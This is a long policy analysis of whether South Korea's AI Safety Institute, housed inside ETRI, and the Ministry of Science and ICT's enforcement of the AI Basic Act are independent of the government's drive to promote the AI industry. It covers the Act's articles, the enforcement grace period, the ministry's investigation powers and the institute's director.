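# The independence of South Korea's AI safety bodies from the government's AI promotion mission

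## The ministry, the safety institute and what independence means

South Korea's main public bodies for AI safety are the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI systems and studies their risks, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), which administers the country's framework law on AI. The ministry also funds and promotes the AI industry, and it oversees the research institute to which the safety institute belongs. Independence here means how far the people who test AI systems, or enforce the rules on them, can reach and publish judgments without steering from the people responsible for growing the industry.

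The ministry's promotional side is much larger than its safety side. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), an Electronic Times article, reports that planned spending on AI performance and infrastructure is 224 times the spending on AI safety and trust, based on ministry figures obtained by Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also holds the rank of deputy prime minister, which came with the post in 2025.

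Legislators merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, the framework law, which both promotes and regulates AI, according to the entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in the OECD's policy database. The Act supports companies through research money, training data, industrial clusters and help for startups. It also imposes transparency and safety duties on generative AI and on high-impact AI, its category for systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The science minister may draw up a master plan for the whole field every three years.

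The safety institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory that dates from 1976. ETRI also builds AI. It announced that its consortium was one of the five teams chosen for the sovereign model project, the ministry's programme to fund home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses). At the safety institute's opening, 24 organisations joined a research consortium with it. *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea’s AI Research Hub* (2024) lists Naver, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and LG AI Research among them, all of which develop AI themselves.

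The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy sits above the ministries and coordinates AI policy across government. Its action plan contains 99 tasks, as 박 (2026) reported on its first anniversary in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*.

The main events so far:

- 22 May 2024: at the AI Seoul Summit, the then science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announces a plan to open a safety institute at ETRI, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024).
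- September 2024: the National AI Committee, with the president as its chair, starts work.
- 12 November 2024: the government names Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, as the safety institute's first director, as MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported.
- 27 November 2024: the safety institute opens.
- 26 December 2024: the National Assembly passes the Basic Act. Promulgation follows in January 2025.
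- September 2025: the presidential council replaces the National AI Committee.
- 22 January 2026: the Basic Act takes effect.
- 17 June 2026: the safety institute signs a cooperation agreement with OpenAI. It extends to safety an agreement that the ministry itself had made with the company in October 2025, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*.
- 30 September 2026: the ministry announces a working group of about 25 people from companies, public agencies and the expert community to help prepare a national AI safety master plan. 김 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*, gave December 2026 as the target date.
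- 6 November 2026: the presidential council adopts a framework for future AI legislation across all ministries, which gives the Basic Act priority, as 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, reported.

### Promoter, regulator, evaluator

A promoter funds and encourages an industry, a regulator makes and enforces binding rules for it, and an evaluator tests products and reports the results. Legal power distinguishes a regulator from an evaluator. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) defines a regulator as a body with statutory authority to impose obligations through means such as licensing, inspection and enforcement.

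By that definition the science ministry is a regulator, and its spending also makes it a promoter. Bae spoke in both capacities in a social media post on 16 September 2026, as *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reported. He wanted a bold foot on the accelerator for research and industrial use, and brakes that work, and he argued that a country still catching up should not slow down.

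The safety institute evaluates AI models, but Kim told the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that it neither approves nor halts their release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The institute also cannot count on seeing a model before release. Kim said that companies do not grant access merely because evaluators want it, and that the institute would have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules.

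The institute's role is also partly promotional. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reported that Kim presented it at the opening as supporting Korean companies "rather than working as a regulatory body". Its present mission statement, Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, still lists the competitiveness and foreign expansion of Korean AI companies among its purposes, alongside risk evaluation. ETRI is a developer, and the presidential council is a coordinator with influence over all the others.

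### Why governments separate the roles

Most thinking about independent regulators comes from industries such as energy, telecommunications and transport, where the state often owned one of the competitors. In its 2012 recommendation on regulatory policy, the OECD called for regulators to make decisions "without conflict of interest, bias or improper influence", according to the OECD's *The governance of sector regulators*.

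A conflict of interest does the most harm when a decision is close. If a model plainly breaks a rule, a ministry that paid for the model will probably still act, because inaction would be hard to defend. If the evidence is mixed, an official who wants the model to succeed can justify waiting for more data, and outsiders cannot tell whether the motive is caution or favouritism. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) describes a similar worry that critics of the US Federal Reserve raised in 2010. They feared that a central bank that also supervised banks might bend its monetary policy to protect weak ones and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor.

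An agency can under-enforce its rules even when the cases are clear and its officials act in good faith. Biber (2009) argued in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies with several goals will systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. His main example is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of its other duties. On his account, this can happen even if no industry has captured the agency. AI policy fits this description rather well. The models a country has built and the chips it has bought are easy to count, but an accident that a rule prevented does not appear in the statistics, and the rule may have delayed a launch.

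Some evidence suggests the problem is general. Carrigan compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that regulators with large additional duties performed worse than others. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* links the problem to agencies whose staff must both support and restrain the same targets, and finds that people in such agencies are less sure how their work connects to the organisation's goals. A ministry that both pays and polices developers is a clear candidate for this problem. The closest foreign parallel is Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which was responsible for both promoting and overseeing nuclear power, according to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book. It was heavily criticised after the Fukushima meltdown of March 2011. None of these agencies regulated AI, so this is evidence by analogy.

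The third harm is a loss of trust, which can occur even when every decision was fair. The OECD considers independence especially important where public and private bodies compete under the same rules. Korea's situation is similar, because a ministry enforces the Basic Act in a market where some developers rely partly on its grants and one team includes ETRI, a public laboratory. Trust matters even more to an evaluator, which has no legal powers. Kim wants foreign authorities to accept Korean test results so that companies need not repeat the same tests in every country. Those authorities will do so only if they believe that a bad result for a Korean model would have been reported as readily as a good one.

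### The case for keeping them together

Defenders of combined agencies first cite expertise. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker testified that the central bank's knowledge made it uniquely suited to the work, and that contact with banks gave the Fed data for monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice chairman position to give supervision more weight inside the organisation.

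Carrigan takes coordination most seriously as an argument for keeping conflicting goals in one agency. Even where two goals conflict, the tasks beneath them may depend on each other, and in some cases one agency then does better than two. His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling while also collecting revenue and developing the resource. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the government divided the agency's work among three agencies. Carrigan also points to the politics of the time, since political and public preferences can shape an agency's priorities whatever its structure. This limits what separation can do. If a Korean president and the voters want AI quickly, an independent regulator will feel that pressure too, though less directly.

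In Korea, the coordination argument is stronger for some roles than for others. Testing a model takes many of the same skills and machines as building one, and Kim expects tests of AI agents to need growing amounts of computing power, so an evaluator can benefit from being located beside a laboratory. Awarding grants and imposing penalties have much less in common, so the argument for combining them is weaker.

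The remaining argument for ministerial control is democratic accountability. A minister answers to the president and the National Assembly, and can weigh speed against safety in public, as Bae did. The OECD partly agrees. It says that elected governments should set long-term strategy and that a complete break between regulator and government can cut useful feedback between them, but it objects to government interference in particular cases.

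Separation also has drawbacks, and Biber notes that splitting an agency is often not feasible. He examines the alternative of having a second agency watch the first, with the power either to comment on its decisions or to block them. A stronger power makes it more likely that the neglected goal will get at least minimal attention, but also leads to more litigation and delay.

### Five tests of independence

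Independence is a matter of degree, and a body can be independent in some respects but not others. Five tests cover the points at which a government can pressure a safety body.

1. Separate legal status: does the body exist in its own right, or as a unit of something else? The safety institute, for example, appears in ETRI's organisation chart in the same list as the research laboratories and the administration division.
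2. The head: who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them, on what grounds? A director whom a minister can remove at will has a reason to avoid bad news, whereas one whom the law protects until the end of a fixed term has less to fear. The OECD sees the choice of nominees, which often happens out of sight, as the crucial moment.
3. Budget and staff: who decides how much money the body gets and whom it hires? Applicants for a job at the safety institute, for instance, have to go through ETRI's recruitment site, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career*. Where the money comes from matters less, in the OECD's view, than how the government settles the amount, and yearly budgets are easier to use as a lever than budgets for several years.
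4. Instructions: who can tell the body what to do? A minister who makes child safety a long-term national goal is setting policy, but one who asks the evaluator to drop a particular company's model from its tests is interfering.
5. Publication: who decides what the public sees? An evaluator that finds a dangerous weakness in a state-funded model passes this test if it can print the finding without the ministry's consent.

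The academic literature supports these tests unevenly. The OECD compared five academic indices of regulatory independence with its own indicators. All six sets of measures included control of the budget, five included who appoints the leadership, and four included the rules on dismissal, but only two included instructions from the executive. The OECD classifies public reporting under accountability. That makes sense for a regulator, whose decisions bind companies whether or not anyone reads its reports. But an evaluator like the safety institute has influence mainly through what it publishes, so publication belongs among the tests of its independence.

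### Independence in law and in practice

Formal independence is the protection the law provides, such as a fixed term for the head or a ban on instructions in individual cases. Practical independence is a body's ability to keep to its own judgement when a minister would prefer a different result. A body can have either without the other. The OECD points out that a regulator inside a ministry may be more independent than one with its own statute, and its slides *Governance of regulators Driving Regulators Performance* (2017) describe independence as "never a done deal". A poor score on the five tests therefore does not prove that anyone has interfered, but it does mean that outsiders have to rely on the good behaviour of the people in charge, with little to stop their successors from behaving differently.

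Independence in practice is harder to measure than legal independence. Researchers have looked at how often an agency's head changes soon after a change of government, how partisan the nominations are, and how often regulators meet politicians. On turnover, the safety institute's short record is mildly encouraging. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government appointed Kim in November 2024, and two years later he still ran the institute under a different president and science minister. But one director is a very small sample, and keeping a post is weaker evidence of independence than publishing a result the minister did not want.

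## The ministry's powers to promote and to regulate AI

The aims in Article 1 of the Basic Act include both protecting human rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act gives most of its powers to the science minister. The National Assembly amended it before it took effect. The amended version has 46 articles, of which 17 concern AI technology and industry and ten concern ethics and trustworthiness (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Article counts are a crude measure, since a single article can impose a heavy duty, but the rules that companies must follow take up only Articles 31 to 36.

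### Promotion

Article 6 assigns the ministry a master plan that covers investment, talent, ethics and the state's response to social changes from AI, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), an analysis of the Act by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The presidential council approves the plan. The current one, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028 and was published in February 2026 under the names of both the council and the ministry. Its goal is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its 12 strategic fields include computing infrastructure, AI models, defence and regulatory innovation, and none has "safety" in its title. The ministry announced its working group on a separate safety plan seven months after the current master plan was published.

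ITIF put the government's total AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. Article 37 is about expanding the funds for promoting the industry, but no article title mentions funds for enforcement.

The ministry can also use data to promote AI. Article 15 covers policy on training data, and an amendment passed in October 2026 requires state-funded projects that build such data to supply it to the AI Hub, the government's public collection of training data. *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reports that the amendment also provides for a single point of access to information on where public and private data sets are. For a small developer that cannot afford to build its own data sets, this may be worth as much as a grant.

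Articles 23 to 25 cover AI clusters (areas where the state concentrates AI firms and facilities), demonstration sites and data centres. The enforcement decree, a presidential order that the ministry drafts to fill in the Act's details, sets the criteria for designating a cluster. Other articles cover specialist staff and expansion abroad, and Article 17 gives small and medium-sized firms priority. The three articles added later are all in the promotion chapter. Article 17-2 covers help with the cost of using AI products, and Articles 22-2 and 22-3 cover AI research institutes.

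The state also promotes AI by buying it. Since 21 July 2026 public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The decree amendment that the ministry proposed in May included a scheme for confirming which products qualify, according to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) by the Seoul law firm 법무법인 세종 (Shin & Kim). A company may therefore need favourable government decisions both on whether its product qualifies for preference in public purchasing and on whether it is high-impact.

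### Duties for companies

The duties fall on providers of generative AI, providers of high-impact AI, and developers of very large models. An earlier newsletter from 법무법인 세종, *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), describes the duties as they stood when the Act and decree took effect.

Article 31, on transparency, requires a company to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and to mark what generative AI produces. A machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a label that users can clearly recognise. These duties do not apply where the use of AI is obvious, or where the company uses the AI only for its own internal work.

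Article 32 applies only to models that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, use the most advanced technology, and could broadly and seriously affect people's basic rights. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of Korea's. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life and send the results to the minister. Officials presented this duty as the first of its kind in national law, according to Jie (2026), *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Act gives no other Korean body a right to this information about the largest developers' risks.

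Articles 33 and 34 cover high-impact AI. The law lists ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- assessments such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- public-sector decisions that affect citizens
- the assessment of school pupils

A presidential decree can add to the list. A listed system falls into the category only if it is also capable of the significant effects that define it. Under Article 33, the company assesses this itself before it offers the product, and it may ask the minister to confirm the result.

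If a company's system counts as high-impact AI, Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires a plan for managing risks, a way of explaining the system's results, protection for users, and human supervision. The company must keep its records for five years. It must also publish the main points of its plans, except for trade secrets, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. Companies in regulated sectors can meet some of these duties by complying with their own sector's law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act.

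Under Article 35, assessments of how a high-impact system affects basic rights are voluntary, but public bodies give preference to products that have one. Here the ministry's promotional and regulatory roles support each other, since the prospect of sales encourages companies to carry out the assessments. The Act also provides for ethics principles, and in August 2026 the government announced a set with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts described them as a declaration of values without legal force (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

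The sanctions are mild. A company that fails to give advance notice, or a large foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in Korea, can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars). For a missing label or a breach of the high-impact duties, the minister first issues a corrective order under Article 40, and the company is fined only if it does not comply. For a foreign company with annual sales of 1 trillion won, which is large enough to need a Korean representative, the maximum fine is 0.003% of sales. Publicity may matter more to such a company than the money, in which case the decision to investigate is more important than the size of the fine.

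### The dispute over investigations

Article 40 allows ministry officials to enter a company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. The ministry added the article on 21 November 2024, the same day a subcommittee of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee met to consider several bills, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. The subcommittee finished in five hours. Its members had discussed the AI bill only once before, on 3 September. Some of their staff said that a confirmation hearing for the head of the broadcaster KBS had taken up the days before the meeting.

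The ministry told members that it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes. A scandal had broken that year over Telegram users who made sexual images with AI, mostly of underage girls, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* recounts. An aide to a committee member objected that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted, and that this contradicted the law's purpose of promoting the industry.

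People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, also criticised the haste, but it had the opposite worry, complaining that legislators had left out sanctions on "prohibited AI", meaning systems that harm human dignity, peace and safety. The ministry itself asked for the power in Article 40, the strongest enforcement tool in the Act, which complicates the claim that a ministry promoting AI will always avoid regulatory power.

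The government then spent the following year limiting the AI Basic Act's fact-finding investigation clause. In April 2025 it said that it might ease the clause through the decree. Start-ups feared that a single investigation could cripple them, and the industry disliked that an outside report could trigger one, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. Its headline describes the plan as adding exceptions without clear criteria.

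The government had meant to finish the decree by the end of June 2025, but the ministry showed a draft to the presidential council in September and opened the formal comment period on 12 November. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release for that draft, lists two grounds on which officials may decline to investigate: they already have enough evidence, or someone has filed a report or complaint for improper purposes. The first ground is harmless, since a ministry with enough evidence can act without a visit. The second requires officials to judge the complainant's motives, even though a complaint from a competitor or a campaign group could be entirely correct.

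The final decree also softened the draft's rule on foreign companies. Under the draft, a foreign company had to appoint a Korean representative if, among other triggers, the ministry had asked it for data after an incident with its AI service. According to 법무법인 세종, the decree that took effect instead applies when the company has been fined for disobeying a corrective order, which happens much later in a case.

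The press release also names the unit responsible for this work, the AI Safety and Trust Policy Division, which reports to the ministry's director of AI policy. It lists a division head and one administrative officer as contacts. Because this division wrote the rules, the ministry would normally settle any disagreement between promotion and safety internally.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The duties have been binding since 22 January 2026, but the ministry is not yet penalising companies that break them. In November 2025 it planned a grace period of at least one year on fines. By the time the Act took effect, it had extended the grace period to investigations and corrective orders. The law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종) reports that the ministry will investigate only in highly exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or other serious social harm.

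The grace period will end no earlier than 22 January 2027, and the ministry has set no final date. Because the grace period is the ministry's own decision, the ministry can extend it without going back to the National Assembly.

Officials have spent the year advising companies. By September, they had received 461 questions through the ministry's online support desk, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). A company with a question about the rules goes first to the desk's web page, which the software industry's own trade association hosts on its site. This does not mean that the association decides anything.

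High-impact AI remains the least settled part of the law. In September 2026 the government was revising its guideline on what counts as high-impact, aiming to finish in January 2027, or by the end of June 2027 at the latest (Seoul Shinmun, *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*, 2026). If the revision takes until summer, the grace period could end before companies have the new criteria. The government could easily avoid this by extending the grace period again.

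Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argued in November that it is unclear who bears which duties, and that procedures for liability and redress are lacking when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, according to 김 in ZDNet Korea. The presidential council decided that month to amend existing laws before writing new ones, so any fix will probably come through the Basic Act itself. Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, are to get separate legislation, 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

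In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product in Korea, even during the grace period. However, there is not yet a body of enforcement decisions that would show whether the ministry treats the firms it supports the same as other firms.

### One company and one ministry

The ministry's powers to promote and to regulate AI interact. For example, a start-up that makes software for scoring job applications might have a grant from the ministry and train its model on data from the AI Hub, so the ministry would already have an interest in its success.

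A company that makes software for ranking job applications first assesses for itself whether the product is high-impact AI. Hiring is on the list of high-impact areas, but the company can argue that the software only ranks applications and a recruiter makes the final choice. The company is not required to ask the minister, and it has a reason not to if it expects an unwelcome answer.

This company does ask, and attaches a description of the service. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to reply, extendable once by another 30. Officials have to weigh the area of use, the effect on basic rights, and how severe and frequent the risks are. These are matters of degree, and two honest officials could disagree about a recruiter who nominally decides but nearly always follows the ranking. An official who knows that the product is one of the ministry's successes might lean towards "no" without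 noticing.

If the answer is no, the company has no duty under Article 34 to write a risk plan, keep records or publish the name of a supervisor. If the answer were yes, the company could contest it under Korea's general administrative law, which allows a company to object to the ministry, go to an administrative appeals commission and sue in court. But a company that gets the answer it wanted will not appeal, and the job applicants have probably never heard of the decision. None of the Act's articles has "appeal" or "review" in its title. Article 9, on recusal, applies to members of the presidential council.

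Some months later, a rejected applicant complains that the software marks down women who have taken career breaks. The ministry must decide whether to investigate. During the grace period, it has to judge whether the alleged discrimination is serious enough to count as a human rights violation. After the grace period, it could still decline to investigate if it considered the motive for the complaint improper.

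The ministry's confirmation that a product is not high-impact creates another difficulty, separate from its grant to the company. The high-impact duties apply only to products in that category, so officials can find a breach of them only if they first conclude that their own confirmation was wrong or that the product has since changed. Any regulator that gives advance rulings faces this problem, even a fully independent one.

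If officials investigate and find a breach, they still choose whether to issue a corrective order and what it should require. The company can challenge an order in court. If the ministry does nothing, the applicant has much less recourse, because a person who sues over an administrative decision needs a legal interest in it, and courts are reluctant to make an agency open an investigation. She could sue the company, but she would lack the records that Article 34 would have required it to keep.

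Her best route may be outside the Basic Act. The data protection law gives people rights of consent and information when AI handles their personal data (양, 2025, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*). The privacy commission, which is separate from the ministry, enforces that law. Otherwise she depends on political oversight, such as questions in the National Assembly.

The ministry therefore has the most freedom when it decides not to act, either by finding that a product is not high-impact or by refusing to investigate. These decisions give no company a reason to complain and usually leave no public record.

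### Should an industry ministry police the industry?

Civil society groups argue that a ministry responsible for growing an industry should not also regulate it. The Ministry of Science and ICT has itself provided some of the best support for this view. Its press release on the draft decree said it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", and Minister Bae presented the decree as a cornerstone of the country's position among the top three AI powers. The ministry also planned a budget to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments, and expert advice on their legal duties. Such help may well improve compliance, but it also makes the ministry something of an adviser to the companies it regulates.

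양, writing in the journal of a state institute for health and social policy, describes the Korean Act as a mix of the European approach, which stresses basic rights, and the American approach, which centres on industry. In this account, the Act puts somewhat more weight on promotion.

The ministry argues that light regulation is the right policy for now. It wanted the minimum necessary rules, given international trends and the growth of Korean industry, and it tried to avoid regulating companies twice where another ministry's law already applies. This is a reasonable position that a regulator with no industry to promote could also hold. The National Assembly also made some of the most important choices, so an independent regulator would have had the same 30 million won ceiling on fines and the same lack of sanctions for prohibited AI.

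The objection is stronger against the ministry's own decisions, which included the scope of the grace period and the exceptions it drafted for investigations. In both cases, the later version was more lenient towards companies. This could reflect a bias towards industry or a sensible response to small firms' worries about a new law. Without a case in which the ministry had to rule against a company it had funded, there is not enough evidence to tell which.

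Even so, many companies think the law is too strict. The CCIA, an American trade association for computer and communications firms, complained in its comments on the draft decree that the term "AI business operator" covers too many different actors, and asked for a clear line between those who build a system and those who put it into a service (CCIA 2025). In BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025), software companies told the ministry that industry feared the duties would hold back innovation and investment. Such complaints are weak evidence that the ministry is independent of industry, since companies would probably lobby against any binding rule.

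Amazon Web Services was more positive. It presented the first year of Korea's AI Basic Act, which put guidance ahead of punishment, as a model for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS sells AI services in Korea, so its praise does little to reassure the critics.

Choi Kyoung-jin, an AI policy expert at Gachon University, made a better point for industry when he argued that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported his view shortly before the Act took effect. Vague criteria also affect independence, because the ministry decides the questions about high-impact AI that the law leaves open, usually in private correspondence with a company. Clearer rules would leave less room for favouritism, even if the same ministry enforced them.

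ITIF partly defends combining the two roles. It considers a single law for strategy, promotion and regulation a strength, because the three depend on one another and a central body can direct money and talent to a common goal. It finds the regulatory part weak, calling the definition of an AI system too broad, labels technically fragile, and computing power a poor predictor of risk. A single law also makes such mistakes more harmful, because a flaw in one part can weaken the others.

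Although ITIF praises the single law, its proposed changes would partly address the critics' concerns. ITIF would leave regulation to the ministries that know each sector, with health officials overseeing medical AI and transport officials overseeing autonomous vehicles. That would take much of the enforcement away from the science ministry, although a transport ministry also has an industry to support. ITIF would also amend Article 12, which provides for the safety institute, so that the institute could test AI systems after their release, monitor failures and publish the findings. The case for lighter rules would then depend on the institute's willingness to publish bad results about Korean products.

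## The safety institute inside a government research institute

Whether the safety institute can publish a bad result about a Korean product depends partly on the three organisations above it: ETRI, the research council that oversees ETRI, and the science ministry.

### The chain of control

ETRI is one of the state-funded science institutes that the National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST) supports and manages. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the law that governs them. The law's opening articles make the council and each institute separate legal persons, funded by government contributions and their own earnings.

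The ministry's influence starts with the council's chair. The president appoints the chair for three years at a time, on the science minister's proposal, from candidates recommended by the council's directors and the heads of its institutes. A notice describing the post lists some specific grounds for dismissal, such as joining a political party or breaking the law in a way that seriously harms the council, and others that leave much to judgement, such as a marked lack of management ability after a poor evaluation of the council. The chair's bonus also depends on evaluation, and in 2024 it could range from nothing to 90% of a base salary of 154 million won (about 100,000 dollars).

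The council chooses the head of ETRI, and its board approved the current president, Bahk Sae-woong, on 19 May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NST Appoints Seung Park and Seokmin Shin as Heads of ETRI*. Bahk was a professor at Seoul National University, and his term runs until May 2029, according to Daum's *Two SNU professors named new presidents of ETRI, KRICT* (2026).

The law also provides for approving each institute's budget and business plan, evaluating its work and supervising it. Article 10 guarantees the institutes autonomous management, which may help ETRI resist pressure from the ministry. It does much less for the safety institute, because the autonomy belongs to ETRI's management, and the safety institute may one day also need protection from that management.

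A minister who wanted to influence a test through this chain would need the cooperation of several people, each with their own position to protect. But the minister also has a shorter route, because the ministry planned the safety institute and announced its director, and the Basic Act makes the minister directly responsible for the institute.

### Article 12 and the institute's legal status

Article 12 is the only article of the Basic Act with the safety institute in its title. According to the Stimson Center, the Act calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute to research and analyse risks to AI safety. The OECD summarises the institute's purpose as protecting citizens' lives, bodies and property from those risks. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's article list, Article 12 is in the chapter on the master plan and the presidential council, two chapters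 before the one on companies' duties.

The institute had already opened when the National Assembly passed the Act, so Article 12 gave a legal basis to an existing body. This offers some security, since only the Assembly can remove the institute from the statute, but Article 12 left the institute within ETRI.

The institute's exact status is unclear. Korean newspapers call it a *buseol* ("attached") institute of ETRI, usually translated as "affiliate", which suggests a separate organisation. ETRI itself lists it with its laboratories, as if it were an internal unit.

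The articles of association of a sister institute, the Korea Railroad Research Institute, suggest how the two descriptions fit together. They allow the institute to set up attached bodies if the research council's board agrees, in the same article that covers where its offices are. If ETRI's rules are similar, a formal affiliate is more secure than an ordinary laboratory because ETRI's president could not create or move one alone, but it would still be legally part of ETRI.

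The institute therefore appears to be a unit of ETRI with its own name, its own director and a mention in statute, but no legal personality, so it fails the test of separate legal status. Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, wants to amend the Act to make the institute legally independent, which would be unnecessary if it already were.

The institute can sign a cooperation agreement, as it did with OpenAI, but a binding contract would normally need ETRI's backing. If a company sued over a damaging test report, ETRI would probably be the defendant. Its managers would therefore have a legitimate reason to read such a report before publication, and an outsider would find it hard to tell legal caution from reluctance to offend a partner.

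### Why ETRI became the host

Placing the institute inside ETRI let the government open it quickly, six months after the minister announced it in May 2024. A separate body would have taken longer, because the law on science institutes forbids establishing one outside its procedures and the Basic Act was still before the Assembly. During those six months, officials studied the equivalent institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, and the ministry presented its plan to a committee that included the prime minister. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* describes a body with three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. Ten ETRI employees were to form its core, and about 20 recruits were to join them after the start of 2025.

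ETRI could also pay for talent. A cap on researchers' salaries had made it difficult for government research institutes to compete with companies. In 2024 the government in effect removed the cap by letting institutes spend their technology royalties on staff. ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, enough to offer a director a higher salary than its own president received. Bang Seung-chan, ETRI's president at the time, said the change had opened a path to recruiting the best scholars, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*.

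The host also had plenty of expertise. At the end of 2023 it employed about 2,700 people, about 1,900 of them researchers, according to MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. One of its laboratories develops high-performance computing hardware and software for AI.

Each of these advantages has a drawback. The people ETRI can lend to the institute have spent their careers building technology and will probably go back to it. ETRI earns royalties from companies that use its inventions, and some of those companies may have products that the institute needs to test. The institute is legally part of ETRI, but its staff have some distance from ETRI in daily life because they work in Pangyo, south of Seoul, while ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon.

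When the institute opened, eight ETRI employees had joined on secondment, two fewer than planned in October. The institute hoped to have 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The Asia Business Daily linked the staff shortage to the decision to make the institute an affiliate of ETRI.

ETRI is changing in ways that could affect the institute. In September 2026, Bahk announced that he would shift ETRI from relying on government-commissioned projects to pursuing national missions centred on AI and digital transformation, according to *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”* (송, 2026). The government is also abolishing the system that organised research at government research institutes around individual projects. Safety testing is long-term work and could benefit from steadier funding. But the more ETRI's reputation depends on its success in AI, the more awkward it will be for ETRI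 to house a unit that reports on AI's failures.

### The director

ETRI and the ministry both had a part in choosing the director. ETRI's president discussed the search publicly and mentioned Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver's AI centre, as a candidate. The ministry announced the final choice, Kim Myung-joo, whose three-year term runs until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). Kim came from a university and had led an international AI ethics association. That background suits an evaluator better than Ha's would have, since the institute may evaluate Naver's models.

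A fixed term gives the director some protection, because a minister who dislikes a report cannot simply wait a few weeks for the contract to lapse. How much depends on how hard it is to end the term early. The law on science institutes has articles on dismissing the heads of institutes and the officers of the research council. The director of the safety institute, which is part of ETRI, is neither, and no article title in the Basic Act refers to the post. His protection against early dismissal therefore probably comes from his contract and ETRI's internal rules, which are easier to change than a statute.

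The ministry could start to enforce the Basic Act fully from late January 2027, so the institute's evidence may first affect real cases in the last ten months of Kim's term. If he wants to stay, he will need the approval of the people whose policies and projects that evidence concerns. They may well behave properly. A single non-renewable term would remove the need to rely on that, but it would also mean losing a good director just when he had learned the job.

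### Six evaluators and five servers

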